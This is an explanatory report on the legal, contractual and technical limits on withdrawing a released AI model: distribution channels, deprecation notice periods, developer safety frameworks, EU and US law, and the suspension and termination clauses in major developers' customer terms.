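# Contracts, cloud distribution and deprecation policies as limits on withdrawing AI models

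## How AI models are sold and what withdrawing one means

Companies that develop large AI models mostly sell access to them rather than the models themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, run their models in data centres. Customers send requests and get answers back. Other companies resell that access or build products on it, so a model that has been on the market for a few months may be answering requests for banks, software firms and government offices that have never dealt with its developer.

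A developer that then finds its model dangerous may want to stop all of this within hours. Its ability to do so depends on who holds copies of the model and on what the developer and its resellers have promised their customers. This problem arises in practice. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US government order, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

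### Weights, the API and the routes to a user

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine what the model can do. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run or alter the model. Holden Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) points out that a person with the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

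Developers of the strongest commercial models therefore guard the weights and let outsiders use the model through an API (application programming interface), an internet address to which a customer's software sends requests and from which it receives the model's answers. Because the customer never holds a copy of the weights, whoever operates the address can end access for everyone who relies on it by shutting it down.

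Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download, so they have no practical way to shut off or restrict the copies other people already have. For this reason, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for restricting AI models after release, leaves out open models.

For a model with guarded weights there are six main routes to a user.

| Route | Who runs the weights | Who holds the contract with the user | Who can switch the model off |
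| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own app (ChatGPT, claude.ai) | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| The developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| A cloud platform where the developer operates the model (Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS) | Developer | Developer for the model, cloud company for the account and the bill | Developer; the cloud company can also block access |
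| A cloud platform where the cloud company operates the model (Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure) | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| A product built on any of these | Whoever operates the model underneath | Maker of the product | That operator, for everyone; the maker, for its own users |
| A copy on an isolated government or customer system | The customer, or a contractor working for it | Developer or another supplier | The customer |

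A developer can withdraw a model from its own app and API without anyone's help. Outsiders are most likely to misunderstand the cloud platforms, because the company named on the invoice may not be the one running the model.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Claude in two ways. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the model, bills the customer and sets the usage limits. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the model and AWS handles login and billing; customers there accept Anthropic's commercial terms when they sign up, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. AWS's *Build AI agents that scale* makes the same distinction.

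Developers appear to have little direct control over their models on Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot access. AWS wrote this to reassure customers about the privacy of their data, so it is only indirect evidence about withdrawal. Still, a developer that cannot access the account presumably cannot remove its model from it, so Anthropic would have to ask Amazon to do so.

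Microsoft's platform has the same split. Microsoft operates OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud, while Anthropic operates Claude there, as InfoQ (2026) reported. Customers can choose a version of Claude "hosted on Azure", which Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes as an Anthropic-operated service on Microsoft's infrastructure. Microsoft confirms that Anthropic operates this version and is responsible for the promised level of service. Anthropic can therefore shut off the service itself. Microsoft can too, since it supplies the login and the machines. O'Brien and colleagues note that whoever supplies the computing power may have leverage over a shutdown.

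Google offers Claude, xAI's Grok and the models of the French company Mistral through its own addresses, according to Google Cloud's *Use partner models*. Google has renamed the platform from Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Campus Technology, *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, 2026), and older contracts may still use the old name. The partners that operate Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock set their own retirement dates for models on those platforms, according to *模型弃用*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's page on model deprecations.

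A *cloud partner* is a cloud company that sells another developer's model on its own platform and under its own terms. Its contract with the developer is the *upstream agreement*, which the two companies usually keep confidential. Outsiders can find out fairly easily who operates a model on a given platform, but they will struggle to learn whether the developer has a right to make the partner stop offering it.

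Products built on a model add another layer of contracts. Make, a company whose software lets customers automate office tasks, offers steps that call Claude. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned customers that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. Those customers' contract is with Make. Anthropic can withdraw the model, but it may not know who they are. O'Brien and colleagues observe that users of downstream applications are harder to identify than paying customers. The company that makes the product therefore has to warn its users and provide replacements.

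Models are hardest to withdraw from isolated systems. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it on classified networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported from the same filing that the company has no visibility into these copies and no "kill switch" for them. A month earlier, the government had argued the opposite, telling a California court that Anthropic might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during military operations, according to The News' *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*.

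Each side had a reason to describe the switch as it did. Anthropic was fighting the government's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and a company without a switch is less of a threat. The two accounts also partly concern different abilities, because a developer could in principle tamper with a model before handing it over and still be unable to stop it afterwards. If Anthropic's description is right, a dangerous model on a classified network keeps running until the Pentagon turns it off.

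### Withdrawal, suspension, deprecation and retirement

*Withdrawal* means ending access to a model for every customer and through every channel. In two early cases, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite both cases, add that neither model had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a model once it is built into other people's software. A withdrawal can also be temporary. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's notice that access would begin to return after the withdrawal of June 2026.

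*Customer suspension* cuts off one customer, usually for something that customer did, while everyone else keeps the model. For example, a developer might block a marketing firm's account after noticing that someone had used it to ask for help with malware. A clause that lets a developer suspend an account for misuse does not by itself entitle it to take the model away from customers who have done nothing wrong.

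A range of milder measures lies between these two. O'Brien and colleagues list limits on how many requests a user may send, filters on the model's output, and bans on particular uses. A developer can also shut out everyone except a short list of approved customers, such as emergency services. This spares the customers who would be hurt most by losing access, but it can fail. In one of the invented scenarios in *Deployment corrections*, a company decides against keeping approved customers connected because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and carry on from there.

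*Deprecation* is the announcement that a model will be retired on a stated date. Customers can still use the model until then. For example, OpenAI deprecated GPT-5 on 11 June 2026 and set its retirement for 11 December. The *notice period* is the minimum time a provider promises between deprecation and retirement.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a *generally available* model, one offered for production use. It may give as little as two weeks' notice for a *preview* model, which customers use on the understanding that it may soon change or disappear. Both promises apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". An *emergency exception* like this one lets a provider shorten or skip the notice period for stated reasons.

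*Retirement* is the date on which a model stops answering requests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were retired from Anthropic's API on 15 June 2026. Besides speed, retirement differs from withdrawal in that some customers can keep using a retired model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. AWS's *Model lifecycle* likewise allows for private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer. Someone withdrawing a model for safety would have to find and end these arrangements too.

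The companies use the same terms differently. At Amazon, a "Legacy" model is already in its notice period and has a fixed end date, whereas at Anthropic a "legacy" model no longer gets updates and might be deprecated later, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Make wrote that Anthropic was "deprecating" two models on the day they stopped working. In a contract or notice, the date on which requests fail is therefore a more reliable guide than the label.

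*Reserved capacity*, which the cloud companies call provisioned throughput, is computing capacity for a model that a customer pays for in advance. Google sells it for some partner models at a fixed fee. If the model is withdrawn, the customer is left paying for capacity it cannot use, unless the contract provides for a refund or a substitute. A *fallback model* is the model that receives requests when the requested one is no longer available. On some platforms, the developer's servers can redirect these requests for the customer. On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic tells customers to build the fallback into their own software, so customers who have not done so get errors.

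### Why a promise to withdraw depends on contracts

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer states in advance what it will do if a model proves to have a dangerous ability. In Karnofsky's example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure users cannot easily get such help from it. The developer must hold the model back until it can provide that protection.

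A developer can largely decide for itself whether to hold back an unreleased model. If a dangerous ability is discovered after release, other people have claims on the model. For example, a hospital group may have paid for a year of reserved capacity under a contract that promises six months' notice, while the developer wants to withdraw the model immediately. If the contract has an emergency exception for safety, the developer can stop the service without breaching it. Otherwise, it must break either the contract or its safety commitment, and only breaking the contract is likely to bring legal action.

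If the hospitals bought the model through a cloud partner, the developer is not a party to their contract. The partner agreed to supply the model and controls the hospitals' access to it. If the developer asks the partner to cut off a paying customer, the partner will want to know whether its customer terms allow this and whether its agreement with the developer requires it.

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers use contracts to get customers' agreement to emergency restrictions, and that they take particular care when a partner has the model's weights. They also wanted contracts with customers whose work affects safety to require a backup plan. Their paper did not test whether such clauses hold up, but the reasoning is sound. A developer that expects legal claims and lost customers will put off withdrawing a model, and a clear clause removes one of its reasons to wait.

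Legal right and technical control can come apart in both directions. A developer may be able to stop a model on its own API in minutes and have no right to, or have every right to stop it on a partner's platform and no means of doing so. Someone judging a planned or possible withdrawal should therefore take these questions in order:

1. **Is there a duty?** A law, a government order or the developer's own published commitment may require withdrawal, or may only permit it. If nothing requires it, the developer is free to let cost decide.
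2. **Is there a contractual right?** The developer needs one against its own customers and another against each cloud partner, and the partner needs one against its customers.
3. **Who controls the switch?** The answer can differ for every channel, and a single channel left open means that the model is still on the market.
4. **What will it cost?** Refunds, damages and customers lost to competitors fall on the companies. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could also cost lives.
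5. **Has it been practised?** A usable plan names the person who may give the order, at night and on holidays too, and the staff who carry it out have rehearsed it together with the cloud partners.

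## What safety commitments and laws demand of a withdrawal

Developers' safety frameworks describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company commits to do about them. None of the three frameworks examined here mentions withdrawing a model already on the market. The EU can demand a withdrawal, and the US government can cut off foreign users. The AI safety laws passed by California and New York contain neither power.

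### What developers promise about released models

The three frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so a newer version may have replaced the 2025 text.

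| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal of a released model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Nearest wording | Regular reports on whether to continue deployment | A review if safeguards are not working as expected | Safeguards "may be updated" after release |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The CEO or someone the CEO designates; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
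| Deadline for acting | None | None, though there is an urgent procedure | None |
| Customer contracts | The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews "major contracts" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Cloud partners | Only as "deployment partnerships", an example of a major contract | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The companies wrote these frameworks mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The frameworks contain much less about what happens if a company later learns that its decision was wrong.

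Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every publicly available model and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what follows for deployment. They could decide to withdraw a model, but no stated finding requires them to. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when a model it uses internally turns out to pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This requirement does not cover new dangers discovered in a model already on sale.

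Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing deployment to make its models safer. In its notes on the April 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) added that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. That freedom doesn't require the company to pause, and it doesn't change what the company owes its customers.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy went further. The version adopted in May 2025 required Anthropic to act promptly if a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place at once. It would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or handing a sensitive subject to a weaker model. If those failed, Anthropic wrote, "we will de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one. Anthropic also promised to prepare procedures for restricting access in safety emergencies, to run exercises, and to document how models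 in a partner's environment met the same safeguard standard. None of this wording is in version 3.4.

Anthropic explains the rewrite as a response to competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The rewrite is a large change from the first version in 2023, which committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not protect a model adequately, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the rewrite, makes the fair point that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Customers and regulators could therefore rely on the old commitment only for as long as Anthropic chose to keep it.

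OpenAI gives the fullest account of who decides. A group of its own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, the CEO or a designated person decides, and the board can overturn the decision. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can handle the matter urgently while its chair arranges an "immediate reaction as needed" with the leadership, which could include a withdrawal. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which favours milder steps than withdrawal. Its examples of safeguards include blocking users and organisations that break its rules, which amounts to suspending customers.

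OpenAI also does not say what it would do if a model already serving customers turned out to be "Critical", the highest level on its scale. That level covers abilities such as helping an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat. For models at that level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind may update its safeguards, and its argument for a model's safety, based on what it learns after release. It sends important changes to a governance function that it does not name. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin, and it is too thin for someone planning a withdrawal, because nobody outside Google could tell from it whom to contact. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information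 with the authorities, but it makes no similar statement about withdrawing the model.

### What governments can require

The EU has the clearest power to have a model withdrawn. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, such as Claude or GPT. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026, a year after the underlying duties took effect. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can make the provider's own proposals binding instead of taking further action. Although the measure is called a request, a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 itself sets no deadline for the provider to comply.

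The Act also uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than this subject requires. Under its definitions, which concern AI systems rather than models, withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means disabling a system customers already have. Ending all access to a hosted model would probably take both. The Commission's power also covers only the EU market, so a provider might comply by blocking European customers while still offering the model elsewhere.

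Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the Act. After a serious incident, a signatory must send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must cover what the company has done or intends to do in response.

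An incident can also overturn the company's earlier conclusion that the model's risks were acceptable. Signatories have agreed that, if this happens, they will restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and reassess the risks. The company still makes the first judgement about what is necessary. All three companies have therefore accepted withdrawal as a possible response, though they did so in a document separate from their own frameworks.

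OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU Code and Californian law, does not repeat the commitment to withdraw. In it, OpenAI commits to mitigating and containing incidents, reporting them within the legal deadlines, and updating its report on a model if a serious incident undermines the case for the model's safety. Containing an incident could include withdrawing a model, but OpenAI does not mention withdrawal. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that framework does not mention withdrawal either.

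California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These duties cover released models, because an incident can involve a model customers already use. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to order a withdrawal.

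New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same design and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments negotiated with the governor removed that ban. The state laws resemble the companies' frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Like the frameworks, neither state law addresses withdrawal.

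The deadlines in the Code and the state laws are all for reporting, so a developer could meet every one of them while the dangerous model is still running. Anyone who thinks a model should be withdrawn within hours will have to set that standard in a contract or an internal plan, because neither the frameworks nor these laws do.

Export controls are a faster but clumsier tool under US federal law. They allow the Commerce Department to require a licence before certain technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without a general rule. Wilful violation is a crime. The government used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

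These export controls fit hosted models badly. Customers never receive the weights, and the department's earlier guidance on cloud computing did not treat merely using hosted software as exporting it. The controls are also aimed at foreign access, including access by foreign nationals inside the United States. A developer that can't reliably identify its foreign users may have to shut out everyone to be sure it complies.

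### Why an order protects a developer better than a promise

If a developer has promised six months' notice but wants to withdraw a model today, its legal position depends heavily on whether a government has told it to do so.

1. Stopping early is a breach unless the contract or the general law excuses it.
2. A binding order usually provides an excuse. Most commercial contracts allow a provider to do what the law requires. Where a contract has no such clause, the general law may fill the gap. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats having to comply with a government order as a possible ground for not performing, if the party is not itself at fault.
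3. A voluntary framework is different. The customer never agreed to it, and the developer can rewrite it. A promise to the public to be careful does not release a company from a promise to a customer.
4. A clause on events beyond the provider's control, often called force majeure, is unlikely to rescue the developer. Its servers still work and no one has forbidden it to run them. It has chosen to stop.
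5. A developer that acts before any government does therefore needs a contractual right to withdraw for safety reasons.

The best objection is that the danger itself should excuse the developer from its contract, but a developer shouldn't rely on that argument in an emergency plan. Under the *Restatement*, performance can become impracticable when it would expose people to a risk of injury out of proportion to its purpose, and a court might well sympathise with a company that stopped a model from helping people make weapons. But this excuse normally requires an event that both sides had assumed would not happen, and a developer with a published framework has described in advance the abilities it fears. The customer's lawyers would quote the framework to show that the developer had foreseen the danger.

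An order excuses only the withdrawal it requires. If the Commission demands a withdrawal in Europe and the developer ends access worldwide, a customer in Brazil can reply that no one ordered the developer to cut off Brazil. The same dispute could follow an export order aimed at foreign users if the developer also disconnects Americans. The developer would answer that it had no practical way to separate the two groups, and it would need evidence of that.

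SB 53 can make a voluntary commitment legally binding, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under that law. A promise there to withdraw a model in stated circumstances would carry legal force in California, and the developer could then argue that the law required the withdrawal. Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a promise that appears only in the better-known safety policy may not count. A customer could also object that the developer wrote the legal duty itself, and a court might give it less weight than an order from outside.

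A more direct solution is to write the safety framework into the customer's terms. Suppose a developer's terms allow it to withdraw a model at once "where our safety framework requires it". The developer then learns that the model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that no available filter stops this. If its framework used Anthropic's wording of May 2025, the developer would have good grounds for withdrawal, because it has tried interim measures, they have failed, and the framework then requires it to remove the model. The customer agreed to this by accepting the terms.

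The clause could fail if it relied on any of the three current frameworks. Each lets the company judge what to do about a released model, and none requires a withdrawal, so the customer can say that the condition was never met. The clause would work better if it depended on a decision, for example that the CEO has determined in good faith that the model poses a severe risk which available safeguards cannot reduce in time. That wording suits Anthropic and OpenAI, whose frameworks identify who decides, but Google DeepMind would first have to name someone.

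Customers will see that this arrangement lets the developer widen its own right to leave by rewriting the framework. They can reasonably ask the developer to limit the clause to severe harm, record the decision in writing, and get their consent before any later version of the framework expands the right. A developer that means to use the clause only in emergencies gives up little by agreeing. Even then, the clause does not bind customers who bought the model through a cloud partner unless the partner has put it into its own terms.

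## Suspension, change and termination clauses in developers' own terms

Google reserves the right to discontinue any part of its Gemini API at any time and for any reason. Anthropic has no equally clear right in its standard business terms, and neither OpenAI nor xAI had one in the agreements they issued in 2025. All four can cut off a customer who misuses a model, but a model that is dangerous even when no customer misuses it is a harder case.

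The documents differ in age, and some have successors. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are dated 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to online contracts. OpenAI's Services Agreement dates from May 2025. A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as quoted by ConductAtlas, has the same rule on when a customer may leave after a reduction in service. Gemini API customers accept both the *Google APIs Terms of Service* (2021), written for all of Google's APIs, and the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* dates from April 2025, but new customers now accept online terms with a SpaceX company, SpaceXSI.

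### Anthropic's terms, ground by ground

Suppose Anthropic discovers that a Claude model on general sale can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody has misused it yet. Could Anthropic immediately cut off a law firm that uses the model to summarise leases?

Terminating the contract is too slow a way to withdraw a model. Anthropic can terminate without giving a reason, but it must give 30 days' notice, while the customer can leave at once. Termination for a serious breach also takes 30 days, during which the customer may fix the breach, and the law firm has committed none. Anthropic may terminate immediately only if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer. Termination is also too broad, because it ends the firm's access to every Claude model, including the safe ones.

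Suspension is faster. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access to "any portion or all" of its services, which is wide enough to take away one model. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but there is no minimum period. It does need one of the grounds in the contract, and most of them fit the law firm badly:

- *A risk to the services, or an attack on them.* A model that tried to break into Anthropic's own servers while working for a customer would qualify. A model that can help someone make a virus is a risk to the public. Anthropic would have to argue that this also endangers the service, perhaps because attackers would rush to use it. An arbitrator might accept that in a real emergency, but it strains the wording.
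- *A violation by the customer or its users.* This covers misuse, and a single user of a customer's product can be enough to put the customer's access at risk. The law firm and its staff have done nothing wrong.
- *A legal prohibition.* This covers a government order. Anthropic only has to hold a reasonable belief that the law forbids the service, so it need not wait for a court. If no authority has acted and no existing law forbids the service, this ground is no help.
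- *A material increase in cost.* This is an odd ground for a safety decision, but it might work. If Anthropic could keep the model safe only by having staff check every answer, serving the firm would cost far more. The firm's good conduct would be no defence. It could, however, ask to see the figures, or reply that Anthropic never intended to hire the staff.
- *A vendor's withdrawal.* If a cloud company stopped supplying the computers that run Claude, Anthropic could suspend the firm without blame. That decision belongs to the vendor. If Anthropic had asked the vendor to pull the plug, the firm could fairly call it a pretext.

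Anthropic could therefore suspend the law firm if serving it became expensive, but it has no stated right to do so if the model became a danger to the public. The suspension grounds were already essentially the same in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024). In its May 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised to "de-deploy" a model it could not make safe, yet its customer terms from a month later contain no matching ground.

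Anthropic could close this gap within a month by adding a public-safety ground to its standard terms, which it may change on 30 days' notice without asking each customer. It would have to do this before an emergency, because changes do not apply retroactively. Only changes that respond to new law or regulation take effect immediately.

### Dangerous abilities and dangerous behaviour

OpenAI's agreement comes closer to covering danger explicitly. OpenAI may limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the rules, or if necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". The term means use of the services by a customer or its end users that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, an infringement of someone's rights, or liability. OpenAI will try to warn the customer first, but may act without notice where reasonably necessary.

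The definition requires *use* by the customer, but not misuse. Whether it covers a dangerous model therefore depends on what is wrong with the model. If a coding model starts putting security holes in the software it writes, any customer's ordinary use could harm other people, and OpenAI could plausibly suspend every customer. If the problem is that the model can explain how to make a virus, OpenAI could suspend customers whose users ask for that kind of help. It might also have a case for suspending customers whose products are open to the public, since the next user could ask. Its case for suspending the law firm would be weak, because the firm's leases would still endanger nobody.

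OpenAI must also try to keep a suspension narrow and to restore access promptly once "Customer has resolved the condition requiring suspension". The law firm cannot fix the model, which suggests that OpenAI wrote the clause with misbehaving customers in mind.

Under its archived *Business Terms*, dated November 2023, OpenAI could suspend access or terminate the contract to prevent a "credible risk of harm or liability" to itself, its services or any third party. The clause covered risks from any cause, so a model that was dangerous in itself would have qualified. By May 2025 OpenAI had narrowed the clause to risks arising from what customers and their users do. It kept that limit in a version for US government buyers, which the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, approved in April 2026.

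xAI's 2025 agreement allows immediate suspension if a customer's use materially violates the contract or raises suspicion of fraud, misuse, a security concern, illegal activity or unauthorised access. xAI may also suspend access to protect the integrity or availability of its services or systems. That last ground doesn't fit the grammar of the sentence it belongs to, so it is unclear whether the customer's use has to be the cause. Either way, it protects xAI's systems rather than the public.

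The company has since rewritten its online business terms. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) date from May, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* from October. The October terms let SpaceXSI block particular requests or answers without notice, or take any other remedial action it thinks appropriate, if it reasonably believes that someone has broken its usage rules. This power is broad, but it requires a suspected violation, and the law firm has committed none.

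OpenAI and xAI have even less room to terminate than Anthropic does. Under the 2025 agreements, neither can end a running contract without cause. OpenAI can do so only if the customer fails to cure a serious breach within 30 days, becomes insolvent or closes. xAI has similar grounds, and it may leave on five days' notice only if no order is in effect. An xAI order lasts a year unless it sets another term.

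### Discontinuing a model

A right to discontinue a model works against every customer at once, whatever each has done.

Google may discontinue its APIs, "or any portion or feature", for any reason and at any time, without liability. A single Gemini model is plausibly such a portion or feature. The newer Gemini terms would prevail in a conflict, but they contain no discontinuation clause, so the general right still applies. If the law firm had bought access to a Gemini model under these terms, Google could end that access on the Friday evening without notice.

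Google does not have to give a safety reason, so it can use the same clause to drop a model that loses money. Of the four companies, it gives customers the least protection. It does reduce one danger of a sudden shutdown, at least on paper, by forbidding customers to use its APIs where a failure could lead to death, injury or environmental damage, and by barring the Gemini API from clinical practice. Customers who buy Gemini models through Google Cloud have a different contract.

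OpenAI's terms give it a general right to "update the Services periodically". If an update materially reduces what the services can do, OpenAI must notify the customer by email, but not necessarily in advance. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, and leaving requires 30 days' notice.

Whether removing a model counts as an update is open to argument. In OpenAI's favour, the clause provides for updates that make the service worse, and it lets an unhappy customer leave but not veto the change. The customer also keeps access to OpenAI's other models. But periodic updating sounds like routine maintenance, and a customer that bought a year's access to one model would say it had lost everything it paid for. The clause probably covers the removal of one model when a similar one remains, but OpenAI's argument is much weaker if the order names the removed model.

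OpenAI also warrants that its services will match its documentation. A customer could try to use this warranty to enforce the notice period published in that documentation, but would have little basis for ignoring the emergency exception to that period.

Anthropic's standard terms let it change its prices and the terms themselves, but they include no general right to modify the service. Anthropic may not need one, because it gives customers permission to use "the Services" without promising that these will include any particular model. It also supplies them "as available" and does not warrant uninterrupted use. Its best answer to the law firm may therefore be that it can remove a model because it never agreed to keep it, which is a stronger position than any of the suspension grounds.

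The firm would reply that Anthropic publishes notice periods for retiring models and that customers plan around them. Anthropic could answer that its terms and the documents they incorporate form the whole agreement, and that the notice page is not among the documents listed by name. The firm might then argue that Anthropic breached the duty of good faith, which California law implies in every contract and which applies here because that law governs most of these contracts. A company that withdrew a model to prevent deaths should have a good defense to that claim. It would still have to argue its case, though, and one more sentence in the contract could have settled the matter.

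OpenAI's and xAI's terms already allow termination over intellectual property risks. If OpenAI reasonably believes that part of its service is likely to attract an infringement claim, it must obtain the rights or replace or modify that part. If neither is commercially practicable, it may terminate the agreement by written notice and refund what the customer prepaid. xAI's 2025 agreement has a similar clause. Both companies could extend these clauses to dangerous models by adding public safety as a trigger, but they would also need the right to switch a model off before looking for a replacement.

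OpenAI has even broader power to remove GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that its users build. Its *Service terms* (2026) let it remove them at any time, for any reason and without notice, and give legal and security reasons as examples. For software that customers install on their own machines, the same terms let OpenAI end the licence by written notice. The customer must then delete every copy, but OpenAI depends on the customer to do so.

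### Previews and restricted programmes

Developers keep more freedom over models they have not put on general sale. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which override its main terms where the two conflict, describe programmes that give only approved customers access to certain models. Anthropic may suspend or discontinue such a programme with whatever notice the programme's terms require, "if any". It offers preview and test services only "on a temporary basis". OpenAI may change its test services at any time without notice.

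A developer that is unsure about a new model can release it as a preview, or only to approved customers, and keep the right to withdraw it quickly, though it will lose some sales. The developer gives up much of this freedom when it moves the model to general release, so that is the time to check whether the standard terms would let it withdraw the model.

Anthropic also has special terms for "Covered Models" that let it keep and review customers' requests and the models' answers for safety, even if it had promised a customer to keep no data. This could help Anthropic discover that a model is dangerous, but the terms add no right to withdraw it.

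### What a signed contract can change

Large customers often sign an order form, which sets out what they are buying, for how long and at what price. In OpenAI's agreement, the order form prevails over every other document if they conflict. xAI's 2025 agreement prevails over the order form unless the order form expressly provides otherwise. Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both sides sign. A customer with enough bargaining power could therefore secure access to a named model for the whole contract, a longer notice period or fewer grounds for suspension, removing rights that the developer has against other customers.

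Signed orders also make it harder to add a safety clause later. OpenAI can update its general agreement on 30 days' notice, but the update does not apply to orders a customer has already signed unless the law requires the change. A new withdrawal right would therefore apply to businesses that signed up online, but not to many of the largest customers until they renewed. For services and features launched after a customer signed, however, an update takes effect when the customer first uses them. If a new model counts as such a service or feature, OpenAI could attach a withdrawal clause to it and bind even customers with older contracts.

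Most negotiated contracts are private. The software company ServiceNow signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in January 2026 to build OpenAI's models into its products. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026), although the Wall Street Journal reported that ServiceNow had committed to a level of revenue. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI could withdraw a model from ServiceNow overnight, how many such contracts name a model, or whether any contain an emergency exception for safety that the public terms lack.

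OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers is a rare public example of what negotiation can change. OpenAI gave up customer violations as a separate ground for immediate suspension and agreed to a partial refund if it discontinues a service the customer has bought. An addendum requires the government's express consent before any "material reduction in Services" takes effect. If removing a model counts as a material reduction, OpenAI would need consent to withdraw a dangerous model from these customers, unless the law required the withdrawal or the government's own use amounted to a Security Emergency.

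### Two sudden cut-offs

Developers have cut off individual customers at short notice for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, announced that Anthropic had ended nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to save it for long-term customers.

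Anthropic's standard terms do not allow it to suspend a customer because that customer may soon belong to a competitor, and ending the contract would have taken 30 days. But the terms also do not guarantee any amount of capacity, and Windsurf may have had a private contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was in breach. Windsurf responded by letting its users connect their own Anthropic accounts, which was possible because Anthropic had restricted only Windsurf and left the models on the market.

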